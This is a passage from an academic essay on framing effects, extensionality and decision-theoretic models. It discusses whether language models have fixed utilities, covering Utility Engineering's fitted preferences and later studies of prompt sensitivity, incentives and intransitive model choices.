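The other assumption is that the agent has the same beliefs after reading either description. Suppose the words "at risk" made the assistant raise $r$ from 0.2 to 0.6. Waiting would then be worth 0.54 and telling 0.46, so the assistant would wait without any change in its utility. Steps 2 and 3 of the proof would use different probabilities, so they wouldn't contradict each other. To raise $r$ here, the assistant would have to disregard the figure in the prompt, but many prompts give no figure.

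Beliefs can also vary with the wording when the wording gives no new information. Blume and colleagues discuss an experiment in which people would pay more for insurance that covered hospital stays for any disease than for insurance that covered hospital stays for any reason. The second policy pays whenever the first one does, and also after accidents. Someone who has a single set of probabilities over states and always welcomes a payment can't value the broader policy less. These people seem to have assigned probabilities to the phrases rather than the events, so a state-dependent utility with one $p$ can't represent their choices either.

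### Cycles and order effects

In terms of acts, a framing effect looks like a very short cycle, with $f$ above $g$ and $g$ above $f$. It is still different from *intransitivity*, in which someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Suppose an assistant ranks three possible replies on each of three values and prefers whichever reply of a pair does better on more of them:

| | Honesty | Care | Brevity |
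|---|---|---|---|
| Best | A | B | C |
| Middle | B | C | A |
| Worst | C | A | B |

Suppose an agent prefers reply A to B, B to C, and C to A. If these preferences stay the same however the replies are described, the agent satisfies description invariance, even though no utility function fits its choices. Conversely, an agent with a framing effect may have no cycle among the texts it reads. The agent in the proof could give $d$ and $e'$ a value of 2 and $e$ and $d'$ a value of 1, which is a consistent scale for texts.

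The standard argument against cyclical preferences is that a trader could charge an agent with such preferences a small fee for each of a series of swaps, and the agent would end up with what it had at the start, minus the fees. A trader could exploit a framing effect in the same way only by changing the descriptions between swaps.

Bermúdez (2022), in *Against extensionality*, calls preferences *quasi-cyclical* when someone knowingly values the same outcome differently under two descriptions. His example is Agamemnon, who must sacrifice his daughter before his fleet can sail. Agamemnon prefers following the goddess's will to failing his ships and people, and prefers failing them to murdering his daughter, though he knows that the sacrifice is both obedience and murder. Bermúdez argues that such preferences can be rational when a situation is complex enough to call for more than one response.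 The proof that no utility on acts can represent Agamemnon's preferences holds whether or not they are rational.

Some evidence fits either category. Arrow (1981), in *Risk Perception in Psychology and Economics*, describes experiments by Lichtenstein and Slovic in which people chose between two gambles and also said how much money each was worth to them. Many put a lower price on the gamble they had chosen. Suppose someone chooses P over Q but prices P at $3 and Q at $4. She then seems to prefer P to Q and Q to $3, yet to be indifferent between $3 and P, which Arrow considers a flat contradiction of transitivity. That follows only if choosing and pricing reveal the same preferences. Gold and List (2004), in *Framing as Path Dependence*, use "framing effect" to cover the effects of changing how preferences are elicited as well as how options are described, and call the former violations of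 *procedure invariance*. A language model's pairwise choices and numerical ratings could also conflict because they were elicited differently.

The order of the options in a prompt can also affect a choice. Suppose a model has no preference between telling and waiting but picks whichever option comes first 65% of the time. If one prompt lists telling first and a reworded prompt lists waiting first, the rate of telling drops from 65% to 35% because of the order alone. A utility on acts can't represent this either, because both prompts offer the same two acts. A researcher can cancel the order effect by using each order half the time, but can't average over wordings as easily, because there is no complete list of them.

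In Gold and List's model, an agent considers a series of background questions before making a decision. It shows a framing effect if different presentations lead it to consider those questions in different orders, and the different orders lead to different decisions.

### Extensionality

A framing effect violates extensionality, a condition that takes its name from logic. A context in logic is *extensional* if replacing one name with another for the same thing never makes a true sentence false. Arrow applies the term to choice, where it amounts to description invariance, and calls this element of rationality "so elementary that we hardly notice it". His example is a shopper whose income doubles along with all prices. She has the same options with $200, when bread costs $4 and cheese costs $20, as she had with $100, when they cost $2 and $10. Economists confidently assume that she will buy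 the same things.

Tversky and Kahneman call this condition invariance and treat it as the most basic of four principles behind expected utility, the one that is hardest to reject. The easiest to reject is *cancellation*, a relative of the sure-thing principle, followed by transitivity and then dominance (choosing an option that is better in some state and worse in none). When experiments showed people violating cancellation, many theorists proposed weaker theories without it, and a few also gave up transitivity, but all of these theories kept invariance.

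Tversky and Kahneman conclude that the same strategy can't deal with framing effects, and the proof shows why. Wakker and Zank's theory drops P4, and a theorist could also drop the sure-thing principle. Each step allows more functions, but only functions of acts. The postulates themselves presuppose extensionality. The sure-thing principle, for example, restricts a person's preferences between acts. If her preference between $f$ and $g$ changes with the text, she has no single preference between them for the principle to restrict.

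*A non-monotonic intensional framework for framing effects* (2014) likewise traces the anomaly to the logical principle of extensionality, not to an axiom of expected utility theory. It extends decision theory to descriptions of options as well as the options themselves. Machina suggests adding the frame to the utility function as an extra variable, much as economists have done with uninformative advertising. Lau, in *Ceteris paribus preferences, rational framing effects, and the extensionality principle*, replies to Bermúdez that extensionality can survive if frames are among the objects of choice. All three proposals avoid the contradiction by keeping $d$ and $d'$ distinct where step 1 of the proof replaces both with $f$.

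## Whether the wording can be counted as part of the state

The most direct way to distinguish two equivalent descriptions is to treat the wording as a fact about the world. The text of a prompt, like the weather at a picnic, could have been different. If each state includes the wording used, a state-dependent utility can vary with the wording just as it can with the user's condition, and the proof's contradiction does not arise.

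To set this up, pair every state $s$ with every wording $d$. One prompt describes both of the assistant's options, so $d$ here stands for the wording of the whole prompt. The utility becomes $u((s, d), x)$, and an assistant that has read $d$ gives act $f$ the value

$$V_d(f) = \sum_s p(s)\, u((s, d), f(s)).$$

The weights that fitted the assistant's choice after each of the two prompts about the user's risk can now sit side by side in one function:

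| Wording | Weight on honesty (safe / at risk) | Telling / waiting at $r = 0.2$ | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| "20% chance at risk" | 0.55 / 0.1 | 0.46 / 0.54 | wait |
| "80% chance safe" | 0.7 / 0.3 | 0.62 / 0.38 | tell |

The four weights belong to four different states, so a single $u$ explains both choices. The same method works for any agent whose choices under each wording, taken alone, fit some state-dependent utility, because combining those utilities gives one that fits all the choices. The proof still holds, because it concerns states that both descriptions share, but a critic can fairly ask why the theory should be limited to such states.

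### Is the agent uncertain about the wording?

Savage's states represent what a person doesn't know when she chooses. Whether the user is at risk is uncertain when the assistant responds, but the assistant has already read the prompt, so its wording has probability 1 and every state with a different wording has probability 0. The assistant averages over the user's possible conditions but never over wordings, so the single function $u$ amounts to a separate utility function for each prompt. Its choices after reading one prompt reveal nothing about the utility attached to another.

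A defender could answer that news about the user also becomes a known fact once it arrives. We can address this by considering the assistant's plans before the prompt arrives, when the two wordings are equally likely. Under the enlarged utility, always telling is worth 0.54 (the average of 0.46 and 0.62), always waiting is worth 0.46, and waiting after the first wording but telling after the second is worth 0.58. An assistant that had to commit itself in advance should therefore give up as much as 0.04 in utility to find out which wording the prompt will use, even though both prompts describe the same user at the same risk.

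It makes sense to give something up to learn about the user's condition, but most people would probably not want to do the same to learn about the wording. Gold and List quote a claim by Tversky and Kahneman that people who show framing effects "would wish their preferences to be independent of frame". But Gold and List also mention evidence that some people stick to their choices after someone has pointed out the inconsistency. So an agent could have a utility that depends on the wording. If an agent reverses its choice between two prompts, that is only weak evidence of such a utility, because an agent that had misread a prompt would do the same.

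### Acts that depend on the wording

Savage's theory also requires the agent to have preferences over every act, meaning every function from states to outcomes. With two conditions of the user and two outcomes, there are 4 acts. If the state also includes which of two wordings is used, there are 4 states and 16 acts, and with ten wordings there are 20 states and more than a million acts. One of the new acts gives the user the news if the prompt contains the word "safe" and delays it if the prompt contains the words "at risk".

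An experimenter could offer some of these acts by drawing the wording at random and fixing in advance what follows from each wording. In *Framing Contingencies*, Ahn and Ergin (2007) consider a similar enlargement for insurance, in which a state records an operation's cost as well as its type. They think this is feasible as long as contracts can depend on the cost, but arguably undesirable because it artificially increases the number of states and acts and the choice data that the theory needs.

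Lipman (1999) makes a stronger complaint in *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience*, using a puzzle. A person can choose $100 or a box, which is empty if the 10,000th digit of √2 is 1 and otherwise contains $200. If the digit isn't 1, standard theory treats the box as a certain $200, because the answer follows from what the person already knows about square roots. An observer could represent the person's doubt by adding states in which the digit has other values. But if the person can bet on any of the first 10,000 digits, that takes at least 100,000 states, only one of which is truly possible. Lipman finds it odd to study people with limited reasoning by having them compare far more alternatives.

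### A utility that fits every pattern

Suppose that a researcher writes ten equivalent prompts and records whether the assistant tells the user or waits after each. Ignoring ties, a utility on the user's condition allows only two of the 1,024 possible patterns, telling every time or waiting every time. The enlarged utility allows all of them. It also yields no prediction for an eleventh prompt, because the value of $u$ for the new wording is unknown until the assistant has chosen.

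Salant and Rubinstein (2008) prove a related result in *(A, f): Choice with Frames*. They write a choice problem as a pair, where $A$ is the set of options and $f$ is the frame, meaning any observable information that affects the choice but is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options. If an observer can't see the frames, any rule that lists which options an agent sometimes chooses from each set will fit some frame-dependent agent. Blume and colleagues cite a similar finding by Grabiszewski that if preferences over a finite set of acts are complete and transitive and satisfy a monotonicity condition, some other choice of states makes them fit expected utility. Blume and colleagues conclude that expected utility gets its empirical content from what the states and outcomes mean.

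A theory of framing can yield predictions if it limits how the frame affects choice. In one of Salant and Rubinstein's examples, a shopper gives each product a weight, multiplies it by the number of advertisements for that product, and buys the product with the highest result. A product with a weight of 3 and two advertisements beats one with a weight of 5 and one advertisement. An observer who has worked out the weights can predict what she will buy after the next advertising campaign. If he ignores the advertisements, he can conclude only that she might buy any of the products. Without the multiplication rule, adding advertisements to the list of states would not have yielded any predictions.

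### The wording as part of the outcome

A variant of the objection counts the wording as part of the outcome. The patient who reads the survival figures then gets "surgery, described by survival", and the patient who reads the mortality figures gets "surgery, described by mortality". These are different outcomes, so the two descriptions refer to different acts and there is no framing effect to explain.

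Sometimes it is right to count the wording as part of the state. Salant and Rubinstein give the example of a matchmaker choosing a man from a set $A$ for a particular woman. Her identity could formally count as the frame, but a match with one woman is a different outcome from a match with another, and a sensible matchmaker takes that into account. Likewise, a patient may find it distressing to read about her chance of dying, and that distress is part of what happens to her.

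But the distress would have to be large enough to outweigh the difference between surgery and radiation over the following five years. It would also have to show up in other choices. Someone who values the same treatment more under one description should pay a little to receive it under that description when she can see both. If she is indifferent because the treatment is the same, the wording wasn't part of what she wanted. And if an analyst can include the wording in the outcome whenever choices vary with it, the resulting utility function can also fit all 1,024 patterns. Savage also requires that, for each outcome, some act yields that outcome in every state. This becomes strange when outcomes include wording, because one such act would have to deliver "surgery, described by survival" to a patient who has read only the mortality sheet.

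### States built from the agent's own theory

Blume and colleagues keep the two texts distinct without adding the wording to the state. The options in their constructive decision theory are short programs of the form "if $t$ then $a$, else $b$", where $t$ is a statement about the world and $a$ and $b$ are things the agent can do. The states come from these statements and the agent's *theory* rather than from the observer. The theory is the set of statements she takes to be true in every possible case.

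Each candidate state marks every basic statement in the problem as true or false, so ten statements give 1,024 candidates. Those that contradict the agent's theory are ruled out. If the agent can rank any two options, the remaining candidates are her states. Otherwise, the states must also record the different ways she might complete her ranking.

In the lung cancer study, "90 of 100 live through surgery" and "10 of 100 die during surgery" are separate statements, and a reader's theory may or may not include the fact that each is true exactly when the other is. Blume and colleagues combine all the survival figures into one statement, $t_1$, and all the mortality figures into another, $t_2$. Someone given the survival figures compares "if $t_1$ then surgery, else $a$" with "if $t_1$ then radiation, else $a$". The fallback $a$ is the same in both, so she is choosing between the treatments on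 the assumption that the figures are correct.

Here is a made-up example with one statement per sheet and a reader who lacks the link:

| True statements | Probability | Value of surgery minus value of radiation |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Only "90 live" | 0.2 | 1 |
| Only "10 die" | 0.2 | −1 |
| Neither | 0.2 | 0 |

If she reads the survival sheet, she keeps the first two rows, and surgery is ahead because 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.28. If she reads the mortality sheet, she keeps the first and third rows, and radiation is ahead because 0.4 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 1 = −0.12. She maximises expected utility both times, with the same probabilities and utility. The middle two rows can't occur, but she doesn't know that. By Blume and colleagues' measure, her framing bias is 0.4, the total probability of those two rows. If she learns the link, she crosses them out, her bias falls to zero, and she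 chooses surgery whichever sheet she reads.

Their theorem identifies when preferences over texts have such a representation. The main condition is *cancellation*, which says roughly that if two lists of options contain the same actions in every state, apart from their order, the agent can't prefer every option on the first list to the option in the same position on the second. It follows that she must be indifferent between any two options that are equivalent under her theory. The proof first constructs a state-dependent utility and then redefines the outcomes so that utility no longer depends on the state, much as Savage did with the bathing suit.

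The same approach covers texts whose equivalence takes some effort to see. Blume and colleagues discuss a survey in which Benartzi and Thaler asked employees to divide their retirement savings between two funds. One fund held stocks. The other held bonds in the first version of the survey and an equal mix of stocks and bonds in the second version. Many employees split their money equally in both versions, which puts 50% in stocks in the first and 75% in the second. They could have kept 50% in stocks in the second version by putting everything into the mixed fund, but an employee who hasn't noticed this can make both choices without contradicting herself.

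This theory keeps expected utility and learning by Bayes' rule. It drops the assumption that the agent and the observer have the same set of states, since the middle rows of the table exist only for the reader. Two agents who read the same texts may not share states either, so Aumann's theorem that people who start with the same probabilities can't agree to disagree no longer holds in general.

The theory can be wrong in a way that the enlarged state can't. On this theory, wording affects choice only through a link that the agent has missed, so the effect should vanish once she accepts the link. Macchi and Zulato's results fit this prediction, because most of the gap disappeared when they made the death figures harder to misread. The theory can't explain why a reader who accepts that the sheets are equivalent would still choose differently. Lipman also sets such cases aside, although he notes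 that some people count them as framing effects. Whether the theory applies to a language model therefore depends heavily on whether the model recognises that two prompts are equivalent.

One weakness of the measure of framing bias is that choices don't determine it. If the middle rows had probabilities of 0.02 each and differences of 10 and −10, and the last row had the remaining 0.56, the reader would make the same choices from both sheets, but her bias would be 0.04 instead of 0.4. The same problem arose with assistants A and B. Blume and colleagues acknowledge that their probabilities and utilities are far from unique.

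### Other formal theories

The basic version of constructive decision theory assumes that the agent recognises every logical equivalence, but another version drops this assumption by allowing states that break the rules of logic. Lipman's theory includes such states from the start and calls them *impossible worlds*. He begins with the truly possible states and the ordinary acts, and adds an impossible world only when it is needed to represent the person's preferences. If she takes the $100 instead of the box, she must think that the box might be empty, so the representation must include a world in which the 10,000th digit is 1.

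These worlds are part of the representation, like a utility function, so nobody has to rank bets on them. Lipman thinks it would be unreasonable to expect people to rank such bets sensibly. He asks which envelope a person should prefer after learning that A contains $10 more than B, B contains $10 more than C, and C contains $10 more than A. Savage doubted that anyone could remove the assumption of perfect logic from his theory and suspected that trying to would "entail paradox".

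Ahn and Ergin keep the ordinary states and let a text matter through the list of events that it mentions. One insurance policy lists "surgery", while another lists "laminotomy" (an operation on the spine) and "other surgeries" with the same terms. The agent has a weight $\nu(E)$ for each event $E$, and when she reads a list of events $E_1, \dots, E_n$, her probability for $E_i$ is

$$\frac{\nu(E_i)}{\nu(E_1) + \dots + \nu(E_n)}.$$

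Suppose the shorter list contains only surgery and prenatal care, each with a weight of 2, so surgery has a probability of 1/2. If the longer list splits surgery into laminotomy, with a weight of 1, and other surgeries, with a weight of 2, the weights add up to 5 and surgery has a probability of 3/5. The agent will pay more for the second policy because she now thinks surgery is more likely, although she values money the same as before. An observer who has found the weights of a few events can predict her probabilities for any list made up of them.

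The effect seems to depend on how well people know the subject. Ahn and Ergin cite a study in which business students at Duke University estimated how likely graduates were to earn salaries in various ranges. Dividing the ranges more finely changed their estimates a lot for Harvard law graduates, but much less for graduates of their own program. The theory doesn't extend to the cancer study, because "34 alive" and "66 dead" divide the patients into the same two groups, so both sheets list the same events.

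Salant and Rubinstein's framework covers many more kinds of frame but assumes less about how each one works. In one of their more structured examples, a person considers only the first $n$ options that catch her attention and picks the one she likes best. An observer who knows $n$ can work out both the order in which she notices options and the order in which she prefers them from her choices between pairs. When $n = 1$ she picks whichever option she notices first, and when $n = 2$ she picks the one she prefers. But if the observer pools her choices and ignores $n$, he can conclude that she ranks one option above another only if it is higher in both orderings, and he can't tell from the pooled data which ordering is her preference. Averaging a language model's answers over many wordings similarly risks confusing what the model favours with what the prompts make prominent.

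Gold and List's theory of decision paths can explain how wording affects even people who know that the descriptions are equivalent. Someone facing the disease problem might accept two principles: that it isn't worth risking that nobody is saved, and that it is unacceptable to condemn anyone to certain death. She also knows that the first program is certain to save 200 people and let 400 die. The first principle implies that this program is better, and the second implies that it is worse. When the problem mentions lives saved, she thinks of the first principle, concludes that the program is better and stops reasoning. When it mentions deaths, she thinks of the second principle and reaches the opposite conclusion.

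Her principles conflict only when she combines them with the facts about the two programs. Gold and List prove that the order in which an agent considers such propositions can change her decision if and only if she has a hidden inconsistency of this kind. On their account, an agent without one would show no framing effect under any wording. They leave it to psychologists to find out which wordings lead people to consider which propositions first, so their theory is better at explaining a reversal than at predicting one.

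### Whether framing can be rational

Gold and List treat this inconsistency as a failure of rationality. In *Against extensionality*, Bermúdez disagrees about some cases. He acknowledges that framing effects are a standard textbook example of irrationality, but argues that the textbooks generalize too far from easy cases. In Agamemnon's case, each description of the sacrifice gives him a genuine reason, and telling him they are equivalent wouldn't help him decide.

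One reply is that Agamemnon should count both reasons at once. Suppose he values obeying the goddess at 6, his daughter's death at −8, and failing his ships and people at −4. If he thinks only about obedience, the sacrifice is better than failing his people (6 against −4). If he thinks only about the murder, it is worse (−8 against −4). If he counts both, the sacrifice is worth −2, which is slightly better than −4. His preference reverses between the two descriptions because each leaves out something he cares about.

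Bermúdez's defenders can object that nothing fixes how much piety should count against a child's life, so −12 would be as reasonable a value for her death as −8. At −12, sacrificing her is worth −6, which makes it worse for Agamemnon than failing his people. But if he can't choose between these values, the natural conclusion is that his preferences are incomplete. Constructive decision theory can represent this with a set of utility functions, where the agent prefers one option to another only if it has higher utility under every function in the set. Agamemnon then has no overall preference, and the description he happens to have in mind may determine what he does. His choice still varies with the wording, so this is a framing effect, but he never strictly prefers each option to the other.

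This account leaves out how strongly Agamemnon feels in each frame, since he is resolved under one description and appalled under the other. But someone can react strongly to one aspect of an act without judging the whole act. Lau's reply, which makes frames part of what the agent chooses, would allow Agamemnon two strict preferences, though it has the same drawbacks as putting the wording into the outcome. Bermúdez's argument doesn't cover every framing effect, and he doesn't claim that it does. The survival and mortality figures don't involve two different values, so a patient who reads both sheets gets the same information twice and has no second reason to weigh.

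The two replies to the poet are closer to Agamemnon's case, because the blunt reply can be both frank and harsh. Suppose a model gives honesty a weight of 0.7 when the prompt contains the word "frank" and 0.4 when it contains the word "harsh". The model may have a settled weight that one of the labels distorts. Or it may have no settled weight between honesty and kindness, and then a researcher can find at most a range of weights. The range from 0.4 to 0.7 includes 5/9, the weight at which the two replies tie, so a model with that range would have no overall preference between them.

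## The view that a model has one fixed utility and the rest is noise

The simplest explanation of why a model's answers vary is that it applies one fixed utility with random error. On this view, honesty has the same weight whether the prompt calls a reply "frank" or "harsh". If two prompts get different answers, either the difference is due to chance or the prompts describe different outcomes. With enough repetitions, every wording of the same outcomes should give the same utility scale.

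The best-known work behind this view is *Utility Engineering* (2025), in which Mazeika, Yin and colleagues claim that large models have coherent value systems, and that these become more coherent as models grow. They argue against the idea that a model's preferences are random or merely repeat biases in its training data. They accept that framing can affect the judgments of people and models, but account for this by giving each outcome a utility that varies around an average and by showing the options in both orders.

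### Fitting a utility to 500 outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and tested 23 models on them. Each prompt presents two outcomes as observations about the state of the world and asks which implied state the model would prefer, A or B. The model answers 20 times for each pair, 10 times in each order.

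The researchers ask about 8,965 of the 124,750 possible pairs. They start with a random batch, fit a Thurstone model to the answers, and then concentrate on pairs whose utilities look close and whose outcomes have appeared in few comparisons. The final fit has 1,000 numbers, an average and a variance for each outcome. They test it on pairs left out of the fitting.

The utilities fitted to GPT-4o predict which outcome it favours in 92.0% of held-out pairs, compared with 50.3% for a program that answers at random. Accuracy is generally higher for models that score higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (correlation about 0.76). Cyclic preferences, such as favouring A over B, B over C and C over A, become rarer as models grow, and occur in less than 1% of triples for the largest ones.

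Three other results suggest that the utilities are more than a quirk of two-option questions. More capable models value a gamble at close to the average utility of its prizes. In larger models, a linear formula can recover much of an outcome's utility from the model's internal activity. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

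### Prompt changes that the checks cover

A good fit shows only that the answers to one kind of prompt lie on one scale. Mazeika and colleagues therefore changed the prompt in five ways, fitted the utilities again and correlated the results. They report these checks for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini:

| Check | What changes |
|---|---|
| Language | The question and the outcomes, translated from English into six other languages |
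| Syntax | Capital letters, punctuation, spacing and typing errors |
| Question phrasing | "Which option do you prefer?" becomes "Which of these choices would you select?" |
| Option labels | A and B become Red and Blue, 1 and 2, X and Y, and so on |
| Unrelated text | A software repair task comes before the question |

The correlations were high in every case. But none of the checks describes an outcome in different English words, apart from typing errors and the like. The check on phrasing, which the researchers call "framing", rewords only the question, so it can't show whether a model would value a treatment differently after reading survival figures instead of mortality figures.

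Translation comes closest to testing this, because it replaces every word of the outcome. The results are stable across languages, which is good evidence that the utilities aren't tied to particular strings of characters. But a faithful translation keeps the emphasis of the original, so a French version of the survival sheet would still emphasize survivors. The software text is unrelated to the outcomes, so that check shows only that a long technical prompt doesn't change the ranking. Relevant text might still change it. The checks also don't vary the deployment context, as a later replication does.

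The correlation can also stay high when the utilities of a few outcomes change a lot. Suppose a new wording raises the utilities of 5 of the 500 outcomes by two standard deviations and leaves the rest unchanged. If those 5 are spread evenly over the scale, the correlation between the old and new utilities is still about 0.98. If a new wording instead doubled every difference in utility between outcomes, the correlation would be exactly 1, even though the model's choices had become much more one-sided.

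A short addition to the prompt, telling a model that it is a particular politician, does change its utilities a great deal. The researchers found a correlation of 0.98 between the model's utilities as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but only 0.13 between its utilities as Sanders and as Donald Trump. Someone who believes in a fixed utility can reply that the model was reporting another person's preferences. That is reasonable, but it limits the claim to the character that a model adopts by default, and researchers then need a way to tell when a prompt has changed the character.

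The order of the options also matters. When GPT-4o chooses between $3,000 and a car, it answers A whichever option comes first. It stops doing this if the sum is $1,000 or $10,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that the model always answers A when it is indifferent but has to pick a letter. In support, they found that averaging over both orders made the fitted utilities predict held-out choices better for many models. On this account, the order decides only near-ties. The same could be true of wording, but the researchers would need to reword the outcomes to find out.

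### Newer models and other kinds of choice

The fit is also good for language models newer than those of 2024. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted Thurstone models to the choices of seven such models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. One set of outcomes consisted of government policies, and the other three involved saving various numbers of people or animals, grouped by religion, nationality or species. Across the 28 fits, one for each model and set, accuracy on held-out choices averaged 0.944, with a low of 0.889.

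Some of this accuracy is easy to achieve, because many of the pairs differ in how many lives are saved, and almost any sensible ranking puts saving 1,000 people above saving one. Accuracy was lowest for the policies, which have no such numbers, but it was still 0.921. The held-out questions used the same template as the questions used to fit the utilities, so the result doesn't show whether another template would produce the same utilities.

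Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, compared the effect of changing the prompt with the effect of changing the model. They gave nine models a description of a traveller and a departure airport, and asked for the probability of each of 300 American airports as the destination. They measured the difference between two sets of probabilities by *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which is 0 when the sets are identical and grows as they overlap less. Llama models of different sizes differed from one another by 0.36 to 0.50, while changing the prompt produced differences of 0.13 to 0.33. When the researchers repeated the same prompt, each model's most likely destinations soon became stable.

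Huang and colleagues conclude that the choice of model matters more than the wording. This fits the idea that each model has a stable pattern, but it is weak evidence for a fixed utility. The prompt changes included the traveller's age and education, the context and the season, which ought to affect where people fly. The figures therefore don't measure how much a model's answers vary between equivalent descriptions, although they also report that the patterns held up when they paraphrased the prompt. The models were also predicting a traveller's choices rather than stating their own preferences.

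### Whether the fitted preferences act as incentives

Zhou and Ackerman tested whether a model works harder for an outcome it ranks highly. Each model wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese to English. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund an outcome if the model's text won. That outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three other models then judged which text was better without seeing what the sponsor had promised.

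The researchers collected 8,400 such pairs. The judges declared a tie in more than half of them, and in the rest they chose the text written for the preferred outcome 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage. A larger gap in utility between the two outcomes made no difference, and letting the models reason before writing the essays didn't help.

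The null result would mean little if the judges couldn't detect better writing or the models couldn't produce it. Zhou and Ackerman checked this with three other changes to the prompt:

| Text compared | Rival text | Share of wins, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome promised | Less preferred outcome promised | 51.2% |
| Prompt urges the model to do its best | No such urging | 76.8% |
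| Prompt calls the model "world-class" | Prompt calls it "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome promised | No outcome promised | 40.5% |

Urging the models to write better worked, so they had room to improve. They also didn't ignore the sponsor, because a promise to fund something harmful made their writing worse. But training had probably taught the models to avoid the harmful causes the researchers picked, so this effect may be a trained reaction to certain topics rather than the result of a general utility.

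The experiment is compatible with a model having a fixed ranking of outcomes, and the good fits in the same study support that idea. But the experiment undermines the claim that this ranking drives whatever the model does. Mazeika and colleagues' museum question is a weaker test of that claim, because naming a painting still states a preference. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most advanced models, and they note that preferences might affect behavior in other settings. If the utilities only describe answers to questions about preferences, we can't use them to predict how a model will trade off honesty and kindness when it writes to a user.

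### Choices that no single ordering explains

A more direct challenge concerns the choices themselves. If every outcome has a fixed score and the noise is the same for all of them, the choices must satisfy *strong stochastic transitivity*. Write $p_{xy}$ for the probability that the model picks $x$ over $y$. The condition is

$$\text{if } p_{xy} \ge \tfrac12 \text{ and } p_{yz} \ge \tfrac12, \text{ then } p_{xz} \ge \max(p_{xy}, p_{yz}).$$

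This is because the score gap between $x$ and $z$ is the sum of the other two gaps, so it is at least as large as either, and a larger gap makes the choice more one-sided. The model that chose between a library roof, park benches and a coat of paint satisfies the condition, with rates of 73%, 73% and 88%. If the last rate were 50%, it would be 23 percentage points too low.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this on seven open-weight models. The models compared jokes, the populations of American cities, the half-lives of isotopes, and people whom a runaway car might kill. The last set comes from the Moral Machine, a large online survey about self-driving cars. Each set had 50 items, and the models saw every pair in both orders and with four prompt wordings. The researchers averaged the shortfall over triples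 of items and compared it with what chance would produce if there were a single ordering.

The shortfall was too large to be due to chance in nearly every case. Pooling different prompts can create inconsistencies, so Chawla and colleagues repeated the test with the prompt and the order held fixed. The violations remained significant for every model on every set. In one violation, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive, and the executive before an old woman, but it would sacrifice the old woman before the athlete.

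This result needs care when applied to *Utility Engineering*, because Chawla and colleagues assume that the noise is the same for every item, while Mazeika and colleagues give each outcome its own variance. A model with unequal variances can violate strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose outcomes A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, with standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 3. The model then chooses A over B 92% of the time and B over C 63% of the time, but A over C only 74% of the time, because the utility of C varies so much.

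Unequal variances can't produce a cycle like the one with the athlete. In a Thurstone model, one outcome beats another more than half the time only if its average utility is higher, and averages can't form a cycle. A cycle that persists over many repetitions therefore counts against both versions of the single scale. The average shortfall doesn't distinguish cycles from the milder violations, so we can't use it to determine how often Mazeika and colleagues' version fails.

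### A mixture of orderings

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model contains several orderings, each of them consistent, and that any given answer comes from one of them. They compare this to a parliament. Millions of people with different values wrote the text that a model learns from, and many others gave the feedback used in its later training. In the researchers' formula, the model uses ordering $k$ with probability $\pi_k$, and each ordering has its own scores $\theta_k$:

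$$p_{xy} = \sum_k \pi_k \left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + (1 - \alpha_k)\,\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_{xk} - \theta_{yk})}}\right].$$

The answer is a coin toss with probability $\alpha_k$, which allows for cases where the model picks at random instead of judging. Otherwise the answer follows a Bradley–Terry model.

Consistent orderings can add up to a cycle. The three replies rank A, B, C by honesty; B, C, A by care; and C, A, B by brevity. If an assistant picks one of these values at random each time and follows its ranking exactly, it chooses A over B two-thirds of the time, because A ranks above B on both honesty and brevity. For similar reasons, it chooses B over C and C over A two-thirds of the time. Voters can produce the same pattern in an election.

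The researchers report an effective number of orderings, which is 1 if a single ordering accounts for all the answers and 2 if two orderings share them equally. Unequal shares count for less, so two orderings with shares of 90% and 10% give about 1.4. An asterisk marks fits that the researchers flag as unreliable:

| Model | Moral Machine | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
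| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |

Human answers to the Moral Machine gave a figure of 2.57. The largest human component, with 59% of the weight, protects children and pregnant women, and another, with 26%, protects doctors and executives. The mixture generally predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single ordering and did best on the Moral Machine and the half-lives.

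If a model's answers fit several orderings, that does not necessarily mean it has several sets of values. Cities have only one correct ranking by population, but two or more orderings were needed to describe the answers of four of the seven models. Denver is third in two of DeepSeek-R1 14B's orderings and 41st in its main one, which looks more like confusion about Denver's population than a difference in values.

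The mixture also doesn't explain why Gemma 4 31B, which has a single ordering on the Moral Machine, broke strong stochastic transitivity there too. The fit allows at most five orderings, and it became less accurate with that many in tests on artificial data, so the estimates close to five are doubtful. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't distinguish a mixture from a single ordering whose noise is correlated across items.

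These findings are hard to reconcile with the claim that cycles almost disappear in large models. The discrepancy is probably due in part to the choice of items. Nearly all models would consistently prefer a kayak to an asteroid strike, and a list full of such contrasts will fit a single scale well. Fifty jokes or fifty potential victims are much closer in value, so small inconsistencies can change their order. The models in the later study are also fairly small, with at most 35 billion parameters.

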